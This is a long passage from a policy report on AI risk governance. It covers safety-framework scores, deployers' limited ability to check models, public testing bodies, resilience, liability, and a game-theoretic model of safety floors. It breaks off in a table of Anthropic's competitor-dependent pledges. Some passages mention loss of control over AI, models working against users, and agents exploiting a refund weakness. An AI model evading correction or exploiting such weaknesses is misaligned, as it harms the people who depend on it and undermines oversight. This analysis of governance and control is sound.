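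Risk treatment was weakest for loss of control, where people can no longer direct or correct an AI system. The median score for measures against it was 6 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 30 per cent. For this risk, the frameworks mostly describe research that the companies intend to do. By contrast, Amazon scored 74 per cent for protecting its models from theft, with nearly three pages of detail, including named encryption standards. Engineers have been protecting data for decades, but nobody has comparable experience of controlling a highly capable model that works against its users.

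Several criteria correspond closely to the five parts of capacity. On expertise, OpenAI scored 90 per cent for explaining how its testers draw out a model's full abilities, while five companies scored zero. On time, Anthropic received full marks for setting how often it tests, while seven companies scored 10 per cent or less. Authority was especially unclear. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. No company promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so a reader cannot tell whether a company could edit an unwelcome result before anyone else sees it.

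The frameworks also set few measurable limits. A framework could, for example, require that attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. No company scored above 10 per cent on setting such limits. Some frameworks allow a company to lower its safeguards if a rival has released something similar.

These scores measure documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a careful company with a short framework may score below a careless one with a long framework. They checked whether each commitment was present and did not judge its quality. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without an accompanying report on its evaluations, despite a commitment to share such results. Other assessors who count research and model reports rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, for instance, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, while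 Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in Stelling and colleagues' assessment.

There are two further reasons for caution. SaferAI, which produced the scores, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores also describe Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. A hospital can therefore conclude from a low score that a laboratory's published promises are too vague to rely on and that the hospital needs other evidence, but not that the laboratory is incapable of managing a risk.

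### What deployers can check for themselves

Deploying firms have adopted AI faster than they have learned to check it. CoinGeek's *UK's AI approach in finance risks harm to consumers and systems* reported in January 2026 that more than 75 per cent of British financial firms now use AI, according to evidence given to Parliament's Treasury Committee. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, found that 84 per cent of firms had somebody accountable for their AI. Yet 46 per cent said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34 per cent claimed to understand it completely. The regulators attributed the lack of understanding largely to the use of models from outside suppliers.

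Human review is patchy too. In McKinsey's *The state of AI* (2025), 27 per cent of respondents at organisations using generative AI said employees reviewed all of its output before use. A similar share said employees checked a fifth of it or less. In Gillespie and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, two thirds of the employees who used AI at work admitted relying on its output without evaluating its accuracy. These figures are self-reported, and people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness, so the true amount of checking may be even lower.

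More staff and better training would help a deployer only up to a point, because its supplier has much of the information it needs. If the bank runs 500 test conversations with its customer-service agent and finds no improper refunds, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. For an agent that handles 100,000 conversations a month, that would be about 600 improper refunds a month. The laboratory may have run far larger tests, or heard about the same fault from another customer, but the bank learns of this only if the laboratory or the cloud host passes it on.

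The bank's own test results also go out of date when the laboratory changes the model. Its engineers cannot see whether the laboratory trained the model on questions like theirs, which would inflate the results. A deployer's expertise is therefore more useful when its contract guarantees test results, version numbers and warnings of known faults.

Few deployers can insist on such a contract. The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’* reported evidence to the Treasury Committee that British financial firms depend heavily on a few American companies for AI and cloud services. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that developers are far too free to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot risks. Liability gives a deployer a strong motive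 to check for risks, but it doesn't give access to the supplier's test records.

Britain already has a law that might help the banks. Since 2023, financial regulators have been able to investigate companies that provide critical services to the industry, including AI and cloud companies, once the government designates them. By January 2026 the government had designated none, according to CoinGeek. Asking for an example of the power's use would have revealed that it did not yet exist in practice, which a list of the regulators' powers would not have shown.

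### Where a deployer's reach ends

AI agents make the deployer's position harder because they act for one organisation while dealing with other organisations' people and software. An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it plan a step, carry it out with a tool, observe the result and repeat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share.

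Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. An insurer might run a chain of agents that read claims, check policies and propose payments. If two of them start to reinforce each other's mistakes, the insurer can read both sets of logs and change either agent.

Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, with agreed rules. Each organisation can still correct its own agent, but it needs the others' consent to change the rules or see their records. In open environments, agents meet on the public internet with no central authority. A deployer may not know who runs the agent its own agent is dealing with, or whether anybody is supervising it.

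If the bank's refund agent passes cases to the bank's own fraud agent, the bank can test the two together. If it negotiates with a shop's agent on a payment platform, the bank can test its own side of the conversation, but whether it sees the other side depends on the platform's rules. If customers send their own agents, a thousand of those agents could discover the same weakness in an afternoon. The bank's engineers could cap refunds or require an employee's approval, but they could not repair the customers' agents or find out how those agents had learned to exploit it.

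According to Reid and colleagues, some failures arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach, and as agents leave the organisation, controls shift towards shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action. They advise deployers to identify the setting before deciding whether to deploy. The setting also matters for the inventory, because a deployer may be able to monitor its agent inside its own systems but not on a public marketplace. The two uses therefore need separate entries.

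### Public bodies that test models

Some governments have built the expertise to examine models themselves. By its own account in 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. Congress gave its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025), about $10 million for 2024. That would pay 100 people $100,000 each and leave nothing for computing. The European Commission reported more than 125 staff in its AI Office in 2025, but many of them write guidance or support European research and industry, so fewer can examine models.

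The European office has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and require access to the model to evaluate it. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British and American institutes depend on laboratories' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

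Voluntary access can work well for years, and it has given AISI much of its experience, but it can also fail without anyone breaking a law. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, developers agreed to submit new models for testing. Rowe's *MPs on AI* recounts that a committee of MPs found the following year that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models. The committee could do nothing about this except embarrass the developers. In remarks published by WiredGov, its chair, Greg Clark, said he wanted the next government to name developers who did not submit their models.

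Two years later the position had hardly changed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which MPs published in November, listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The second was that no statute gives public bodies access to models, and the third was that nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims. The committee pointed out that AISI is not a regulator, and that cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a new model before release or that anyone will act if AISI and a company reach different conclusions about a model.

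The evidence on verification given to the committee matched the uneven scores of the safety frameworks. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but that they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Independent evaluators have no guaranteed access. Because each company also defines "unsafe" for itself, its promise is difficult to test.

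The committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to support their claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access, with a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially. It would give the legal powers, including the power to halt a system, to a new regulator separate from AISI. AISI's researchers could then keep working closely with laboratories without having to punish them. But the regulator would depend on AISI for much of its evidence, and laboratories may talk less freely to researchers whose findings can lead to a penalty.

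A British law would have limited reach in any case. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling in Britain, but a laboratory might then delay its British release or publish the weights abroad for anyone to download.

The government has so far relied on requests. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that independent experts assess how well companies manage their risks, and offered AISI's help with evaluations. He asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, as reported in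 ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

An authority with full legal access would still lack expertise, and money could not quickly fix that. AISI wrote in a letter to Burnham that there is no reliable evidence that existing methods can oversee and control much more powerful systems, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. This helps explain the 6 per cent median for loss of control. Laboratories have written down few convincing measures partly because nobody has yet shown which ones would work. An authority that forced a laboratory to hand over every record might still find no test that shows which measures are effective.

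### Capacity to cope when safeguards fail

If nobody can be sure that a model is safe, the people it might harm need their own ways to protect themselves. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI capabilities while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. They argue that controlling models at the source gets harder as training gets cheaper. In 2020, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and within two years another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

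They divide adaptation by the point at which it interrupts the harm. Suppose a criminal tries to steal patients' records by using AI to write convincing emails to the hospital's staff. The hospital can act at three points without the laboratory's help. It can avoid some attempts by keeping staff contact details off its website. It can defend itself by training staff, flagging suspicious messages and limiting who can open sensitive files. If the theft succeeds, it can still remedy some of the damage, for instance by warning patients before the criminal contacts them.

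Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people assess the risks, choose responses, then carry them out and measure the results. They define resilience as the capacity to go round this cycle. Assessing the risks takes information and expertise, choosing a response takes the authority to decide, carrying it out takes time and money, and measuring the results takes information. Hospitals often don't measure the results. A hospital that has trained its staff to recognise fraudulent emails knows little about its defences until it sends them a harmless imitation and counts how many click on it.

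In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this kind of capacity for whole countries, using three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers background conditions, such as how far a country depends on digital services. Coping capacity covers the means to respond and recover straight after a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

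Their trial on Australia produced sensible suggestions, including larger medical stockpiles and better government cybersecurity, but it also showed how few measures were available. They had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable scores for other countries, so they could not tell whether Australia's results were good enough. They found a useful international index for health security but no equivalent for cybersecurity. Many of their sources were rankings, and a country can rank tenth in the world and still be badly prepared if most others are worse. They sensibly gave Australia no overall score.

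In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) reversed the method to ask how a company that deploys AI agents affects everyone else's capacity. They wrote 16 indicators, including whether customers can halt an agent, whether its actions are logged and whether the company repairs harm. They searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages.

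Microsoft's documents were strongest on safety measures the company can also sell, such as control over agents' identities, evaluation of agents' abilities and security products. They were weaker on fixed red lines, duties to shut an agent down, remedies for people harmed and disclosure of incidents, all commitments that might cost the company money. Risk thresholds produced 25 matching passages, more than any other indicator, yet fixed red lines were among the gaps, which suggests that counting mentions of a safeguard is a poor way to find out whether a company has it.

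The study covers only Microsoft and, like the scoring of safety frameworks, assesses what is disclosed, so the company may have measures it does not publish. But a hospital choosing a supplier can ask about the same indicators and request a demonstration. If the supplier claims that customers can halt an agent, a hospital employee can try halting one during a trial.

Even a firm with the means to adapt may not start adapting. In *Learning to adapt*, Berkhout, Hertin and Gann (2006) studied how nine British house-building and water companies responded to climate change. They compared adaptation to organisational learning, in which an organisation notices that a routine no longer works and replaces it. The companies struggled because the signals of climate change were weak and ambiguous, and managers could not be sure that a given measure would benefit the company. The researchers concluded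 that organisations rarely adapt on their own, since policy and market conditions influence what they do and they draw on knowledge and other resources from outside.

The two industries suggest why some firms learn about their failures more easily than others. A water company that runs short in a drought hears about it from its customers and its regulator. A house-builder has usually sold the house long before it floods, so the owner bears the damage and the builder may never hear of it. AI firms differ in the same way. The hospital's doctors see dangerous drafts, but usually one at a time, and each could look like an ordinary slip. The software company could see the pattern across fifty hospitals if all of them sent it their errors. Until they do, its engineers may believe that the assistant is working well.

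### When one level's strength weakens another

Capacity at one level can reduce capacity at the next. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees. Boeing's 737 MAX included new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. MCAS activated on faulty readings and contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

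The FAA had the legal authority to examine MCAS as closely as it liked. But *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), a report by experts from American agencies and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that FAA staff knew too little about the software and were too little involved to assess Boeing's checks independently. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded perceived undue pressure.

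Delegation can weaken several parts of a regulator's capacity at once. The engineers who understand the newest system work for the manufacturer, while the regulator's engineers get less practice at analysing such systems and become less able to notice what is missing from the manufacturer's account. The regulator keeps all its formal authority, so a list of its powers would not reveal the loss.

Something similar could happen with AI. Laboratories can outbid public bodies for researchers, so some of the expertise they gain might otherwise have gone to the authorities that are supposed to check them. Deployers could lose expertise too. If the hospital closes its small testing team because the software company's tests are better, it saves money and probably loses little at first. But after a few years, nobody at the hospital may be able to tell whether the company's tests are still good.

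The case for delegation is nevertheless strong. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. The manufacturer's engineers also know the design best, and an official repeating their routine calculations may add delay but little safety. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended the delegation system in January 2020. That December, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve individual delegates and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

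The same reasoning applies to AI, probably more strongly. A laboratory can test a model during training, when an outsider would struggle to keep up. AISI could not repeat every test of every version even with several times its budget, and trying would be wasteful. But an FAA delegate checks a design against public standards, under authority that the FAA grants and can withdraw. A British laboratory judging its own model has no delegated authority and works largely to standards it wrote itself, so the arrangement lacks the main protections that aviation had even before the crashes.

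An authority that leaves most testing to laboratories can maintain its own ability to test by picking a few results without warning and reproducing them from scratch. Its staff would need access to the model, the original test and enough computing power to rerun it. If they cannot reproduce a result, they have found either a fault in the laboratory's work or a gap in their own ability to check it.

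## Working out when one level leaves safety to another

A laboratory that can make its model safer may still choose not to, because the work costs money and somebody else may have to do it anyway. If the law requires the software company to make the hospital's assistant safe before selling it, the laboratory can spend less on the safety of the underlying model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, worked out when this is profitable. They describe a game, a simplified situation in which each party does whatever earns it most, given what it expects the others to do. Their main finding is that a weak safety rule for deployers alone can leave the finished product less safe than no rule would.

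### The order of play

A regulator first announces safety floors, or minimum levels of safety, for the developer, the deployer or both. The deployer is a firm that adapts a model to one field, like the software company in the hospital example. The two firms then agree on how to share the revenue. The developer invests in safety and hands over the model. Finally, the deployer adds as much further safety as it chooses and sells the product. Either firm can walk away, in which case neither earns anything.

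In the simplest version, safety is the product's only quality and a single number measures it.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b₀ | Safety of the model when the developer hands it over |
| b₁ | Safety of the finished product |
| r | Revenue from each unit of safety in the finished product |
| d | Developer's share of the revenue, between 0 and 1 |
| c₀, c₁ | How expensive safety work is for the developer (c₀) and the deployer (c₁) |

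Each firm's payoff is its revenue minus its costs:

- Developer: d·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²
- Deployer: (1 − d)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

Both firms earn from the safety of the finished product, but each pays only for the safety it adds. Each firm's cost rises with the square of its improvement, so an improvement twice as large costs four times as much.

The game is easiest to solve backwards. When the deployer moves, the developer has already chosen b₀. One more unit of safety brings the deployer (1 − d)·r in revenue and costs it 2c₁·(b₁ − b₀), which rises with every unit it adds. It stops where the two are equal:

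b₁ = b₀ + (1 − d)·r / (2c₁)

Without a rule, the deployer adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives. If a floor requires more than this, the deployer does just enough to meet it, or withdraws if that would mean a loss.

The developer foresees all this. Without rules, each unit it adds raises the final safety by one unit, which earns it d·r and costs it 2c₀·b₀. It therefore stops at:

b₀ = d·r / (2c₀)

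A floor F on the deployer gives the developer the option of doing so little that the deployer must do most of the work to reach the floor. The product's safety is then F whatever the developer does, so the developer does as little as it can without driving the deployer away. That minimum is F − √((1 − d)·r·F / c₁), or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If the developer has its own floor, it cannot go below that either. The developer takes this option if it earns more that way than it would otherwise.

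### A worked example

For illustration, suppose that r = 2, c₀ = c₁ = 1, and d is fixed at one half (these figures are not from the paper). Each firm then earns b₁ minus the square of what it adds.

| Safety floor | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 on the deployer | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 on the deployer | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0 |
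| 0.6 on the developer | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 on the developer and 1.2 on the deployer | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The floor of 0.9 lowers safety by a tenth, even though the product was already safer than the floor requires. If the developer now invests nothing, the deployer must supply the whole 0.9 at a cost of 0.81. The deployer loses most of its profit but still earns 0.09, so it stays in business. The developer saves 0.25 in costs and loses only 0.10 in revenue, so it is better off investing nothing.

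A floor of 1.2 on the deployer raises safety, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the deployer from leaving, and the deployer earns nothing. With a floor of 0.6 on the developer alone, safety rises to 1.1, and the deployer benefits from work it did not pay for.

Floors on both firms leave each of them better off than no rules, but the firms could not get the same result by simply agreeing to do the extra work. Suppose they promise each other to add 0.6 each. Once the developer has done so, the deployer earns 0.85 by adding its usual 0.5 and only 0.84 by keeping its promise. The developer can foresee that the deployer will break the promise, leaving it with 0.74 instead of the 0.75 it earns without the agreement, so it doesn't do the extra work either. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device because it makes such promises believable, and they suggest this may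 be one reason firms sometimes ask to be regulated. Much higher floors can also benefit both firms. In the example, floors of 1.0 and 2.0 would double the product's safety and earn each firm 1.00.

### When a weak floor backfires

Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple game, whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some floor on the deployer will lower safety. Such a floor must be below the level of safety the firms would reach without it, and the developer must earn more by letting the deployer just meet the floor than it would without one. In the example, floors between 0.75 and 1.0 meet both conditions, while a floor at or above 1.0 cannot lower safety.

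"Weak" therefore means weak compared with what the firms would have done anyway. A demanding rule in a careful industry can be weaker than a modest rule in a careless one. A regulator knows what its own rule requires but usually has to guess what the firms would have done without it.

The result also holds in a fuller game where the firms invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues prove it for cases in which both firms would invest in both performance and safety without a rule, unless work on one makes the other much more expensive. If the market pays only for performance, safety starts at zero, so no rule can lower it.

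The researchers also simulated one developer with three deployers in different fields. In the paper's first version (March 2025), a floor of 1.2 on the deployers alone made two of the three products less safe than without rules. Adding a floor of 0.8 on the developer prevented this and made the least safe product safer. In the revised version (June 2025), the example has different details, and a deployer-only floor lowers safety in all three fields. Since the researchers chose the costs and revenues, these simulations show that a deployer-only floor can backfire with several deployers, but not how often it would.

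The three deployers in the revised example all face the same floor, but real rules often cover only one sector. To extend the worked example to that case, suppose the developer sells to a hospital supplier and a bank supplier on the same terms. Without rules, it invests 1.0, because the same work now earns money from both suppliers, and both products reach 1.5. If a health regulator sets a floor of 1.4 for the hospital supplier, the developer earns most by investing only 0.5. The hospital product then falls to 1.4, and the bank product, which no rule covers, falls to 1.0.

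A floor on the developer does not help if it is too low. With floors of 0.2 on the developer and 0.9 on the deployer, the developer in the original example invests 0.2 and safety is still 0.9.

### How far the assumptions hold

The example fixes the revenue shares, but real firms can renegotiate in response to a new rule. Laufer and colleagues tested this in 49,686 simulated games under three common accounts of bargaining, and some floors backfired under each. Bargaining can still narrow the range of floors that backfire. If the two firms in the example choose the shares that maximise the product of their payoffs, known as Nash bargaining, a floor of 0.9 no longer lowers safety. They cut the developer's share to about a fifth, at which point the developer would lose as much revenue by investing nothing as it would save. Only floors between about 0.93 and 1.0 still backfire. A small software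 company that has to accept a laboratory's standard contract cannot protect itself this way.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes an alternative game, with one developer and several competing deployers, and finds that minimum safety requirements don't backfire. Accidents cost the deployers money, through lost reputation or fines, so they will pay more for a safer model. In this game, a minimum requirement for deployers never reduces anyone's safety investment, and one for the developer never reduces total investment.

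Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler costs in Laufer and colleagues' game and its lack of direct competition and fee bargaining. The order of play probably matters too. In Tsoy's game, the developer invests before the firms agree on a fee, so a developer that hands over a less safe model has less to charge for. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the shares are set before the developer decides how much to invest. A deployer could therefore lower the risk of backfiring by tying the price to test results on the version it receives. Neither paper checks its predictions against the behaviour of real firms.

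Even in Tsoy's game, one firm leaves safety to another. When the developer does more for safety, each deployer does less, sometimes nothing, although total safety does not fall. The developer may also invest less than would be best for the industry, because its work benefits every deployer and the fees do not fully repay it. Tsoy finds that developers invest more when they charge a subscription than when they charge by the amount of text processed, because charging by use discourages deployers from using the model and leaves less profit to share.

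Treating safety as one number assumes that the deployer can replace whatever the developer leaves out. Laufer himself wrote in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East, July 2026) that a company building software to summarise clinical notes cannot easily find weaknesses it has inherited from the model. If the deployer cannot do the missing work, it cannot meet a floor that covers all of safety, so a developer that wants the sale has to do the work. But if the regulator measures only part of safety, such as wrong doses in discharge letters, the laboratory can save money on resistance to hidden instructions without the software company failing the test. The game also assumes that deployers never make a model less safe, though further training can do that.

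The assumption that safety earns revenue is doubtful in some markets. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recalls that Ford offered seat belts for $9 extra in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from its safety campaign, at a time when carmakers used to say "Safety doesn't sell." If safety doesn't sell an AI product either, deployers have little market incentive for safety that a weak floor could damage. Backfiring is a bigger concern where customers already pay for safety, as hospitals and banks might.

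Both games assume perfect compliance. Suppose the developer in the example invests nothing because it expects the deployer to obey the floor of 0.9. The deployer earns 0.09 if it obeys, but 0.25 if it ignores the rule and adds its usual 0.5. If it expects a penalty of less than 0.16, it will cheat, and the product's safety will be 0.5, half of what it was without the rule. A regulator that announces a floor but rarely inspects could produce this result if the developer takes the rule more seriously than the deployer does.

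Laufer and colleagues' payoffs leave out patients and other outsiders, so a pair of safety floors can make both firms better off and still leave patients with far too much risk. Liability is one way to make the firms bear outsiders' losses.

### Liability, indemnities and insurance

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Suppose each unit of safety in the worked example also spares outsiders 0.4 in losses, until safety reaches 2.0 and no losses remain. Without rules, safety is 1.0 and outsiders lose 0.4. If the deployer must pay for these losses, each unit of safety is worth 1.4 to it instead of 1.0. The deployer then adds 0.7 instead of 0.5, and safety rises to 1.2.

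The developer still invests 0.5 in this case. A liable deployer adds the same amount however much the developer invests, so the developer cannot make it do more by investing less. The floor of 0.9 backfired because it fixed the final result and left the deployer to close any gap. Liability for deployers alone is therefore less likely to backfire than a weak floor, at least in this simple setting.

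If the two firms share liability equally, each adds 0.6, so safety is again 1.2, at a slightly lower total cost. The division matters more when one firm can do the work more cheaply. If safety work costs the developer half as much as before, safety reaches 1.9 when the developer is liable and 1.7 when the deployer is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the same principle from the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law: liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the least cost. If several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little.

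Courts may not follow this principle. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, product liability law is difficult to apply to the provider of a defective model, while a human supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability. In the hospital, that supervisor is the doctor who signs the letter. California's AB 316 also does not settle whether the laboratory, the software company or the hospital should pay when an AI agent causes harm.

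The size of the penalty matters too. California's SB 1047, which never became law, would have let the state seek penalties of up to 30 per cent of a model's development costs, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 2*. For a model that cost $200 million, the maximum would have been $60 million. SB 53, which did become law, caps penalties at $1 million. That amount is unlikely to change a large laboratory's budget, though the publicity from a penalty might.

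A firm also has less reason to prevent harm if it expects to pay for only part of it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) shows that deployers check too little whenever they bear less than the full cost of failures, and that checking disappears as their share approaches zero. Deployers can escape part of the cost because courts are weak or because the harm is spread thinly and appears late. In the example, if only a quarter of the losses lead to a successful claim, a liable deployer adds 0.55 instead of 0.7. Bankruptcy has a similar effect. A software company worth €2 million cannot pay a €20 million claim, so it has little financial reason to worry about the other €18 million.

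Contracts can move liability after the law has assigned it. If the law makes the laboratory liable but its contract requires the software company to indemnify it, meaning to cover its losses, the company pays and the laboratory loses its incentive. In the example with the cheaper developer, such a clause would reduce safety from 1.9 to 1.7. This lost incentive is the practical danger of the freedom to pass on liability, which the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised in Britain. The patient has no say in the clause, because the contract divides the cost only between the firms that signed it.

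The laboratory can also indemnify the software company against losses that the laboratory's model causes. This gives the laboratory a reason to find faults, but if the indemnity covers every loss, the software company has less reason to check for them. A sensible clause would exclude losses from the software company's own changes and from uses the laboratory had warned against. The software company should also look for a cap on payments. If the contract limits them to a year's fees of €100,000, the laboratory would pay only 2 per cent of a €5 million loss.

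A contract could also copy the pair of floors, with the laboratory promising a minimum result on agreed tests and the software company promising a minimum for the finished product. Laufer and colleagues point out that floors can be seen as a richer kind of contract than one that simply divides revenue. The difficulty is proving a breach, which requires a test that both sides, and eventually a court, will accept.

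Insurance spreads losses and makes victims more likely to be paid, but it can also weaken prevention. If a policy covers every claim for a premium that doesn't depend on safety, the liable deployer in the example goes back to adding 0.5. If the deployer has to bear half of each claim, it adds 0.6. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* counts compulsory insurance among the measures that make deployers bear the risk they create. That is true only if the insurer can tell a careful deployer from a careless one and charges the careless one more. The insurer would need logs, version numbers and test results, which many deployers cannot get from their suppliers.

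*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes capping a deployer's liability as a reward for operating its AI agent within limits that the affected community has authorised. The deployer would post a bond, which would be the most it could owe for harm within those limits, and its liability for harm outside them would be uncapped. It would have a strong reason to stay within the limits but less reason to prevent very large losses there. With a bond of €1 million, it would pay the same for harm of €5 million as for harm of €50 million. The bond would therefore have to match the worst plausible accident, which is hard to estimate for a new kind of agent.

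### Regulating uses or models

Many people argue that governments should regulate what firms do with AI rather than the models themselves. The Centre for Future Generations observes that general abilities, such as understanding and writing text, are dangerous or useful depending on how people use them. A model that drafts letters may need few safeguards in a school office and many in a hospital. The hospital and the company that supplies its software know which drugs are easy to confuse and who will read the draft, but the laboratory that built the model does not. Deployers are also the last to change a product before it reaches the public.

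*Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) describes a hiring system that ranked applicants lower for having attended a women's college. The system had inherited the bias from past hiring decisions, and the employer used it without meaningful oversight. A general test of the model might well have missed this. Terren also objects that the same risk classification can cover a multinational with lawyers and audit procedures and a small recruitment platform with neither. He criticises the EU's AI Act for concentrating more on models than on the places that use them. This criticism is only partly fair, because the Act defines many high-risk systems by their use.

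But in Laufer and colleagues' game, a rule on how models are used also changes what the laboratory does. In his article, Laufer compares such a rule to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who can then relax their own checks. The comparison also gives the other side some support, since a restaurant can smell bad fish, send it back and change supplier. A software company has more trouble detecting a flaw in a model, and changing supplier may mean rebuilding its product.

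Fixing a flaw once at the laboratory may also cost less than leaving it to deployers, because a flaw in a widely used model appears in every product built on it. If 200 companies each spend €50,000 working around the flaw, they spend €10 million in total, and some will do it badly. Deployers often have only instructions and filters, and the Centre for Future Generations notes that people can get around these with plain written text. The Centre therefore favours holding developers liable when their models directly cause harm.

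Rules for models alone have the opposite weakness. Laufer and colleagues warn that they risk giving a "free pass" to deployers that want to make money from dangerous uses. No requirement on the laboratory would make a hospital give its doctors time to read the drafts. Tsoy adds that a very strict minimum safety standard for the developer could drive it out of the market, and deployers would then lose the model.

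The stronger case is for duties at both levels, each covering work the other level cannot easily do. Legislatures often cannot pass both at once, and supporters of a weak rule may hope it leads to a stronger one. It could equally persuade people that the problem has been dealt with. The essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* considers both possibilities and finds the evidence unclear. In the meantime, a rule for deployers alone can do the kind of damage the game describes, although Laufer says the game does not measure any existing law.

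A legislature that wants to regulate deployers first could add a modest requirement that laboratories not fall below their present level of safety. In the worked example, a floor of 0.5 leaves the developer no worse off than having no rules, because it already invests that much without them, and the floor prevents every deployer floor from backfiring. The regulator would need a record of how each laboratory's models perform on safety tests before the rule for deployers takes effect.

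## Checking whether commitments survive competition

Where no law sets minimum safety standards for laboratories, deployers and governments have to rely on the laboratories' promises. Many of these promises have conditions, and some depend on what rival laboratories do. A reader can find the conditions by asking what triggers the promise, who judges whether that has happened, whether the promise depends on rivals, who can change it, and how much notice they must give.

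Suppose the laboratory that developed the hospital's assistant promises to delay any new model that gives dangerous medical advice. If the laboratory's managers decide what counts as dangerous and can change the promise without notice, the hospital knows only what they intend today. If an outside tester decides, and changes to the promise take effect after 90 days, the hospital at least has time to look for another supplier.

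### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training" if its models' abilities outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic says it made this pledge regardless of whether other developers would do the same.

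Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, separates the plans the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. For example, it recommends that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, every laboratory should have a strong argument that even state-backed thieves could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans for that stage include ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and published reports.

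An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors. "Highly capable" here means able to automate AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Limit of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
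| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed | One competitor without a strong argument is enough to prevent it from applying |
| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | No duty to delay |

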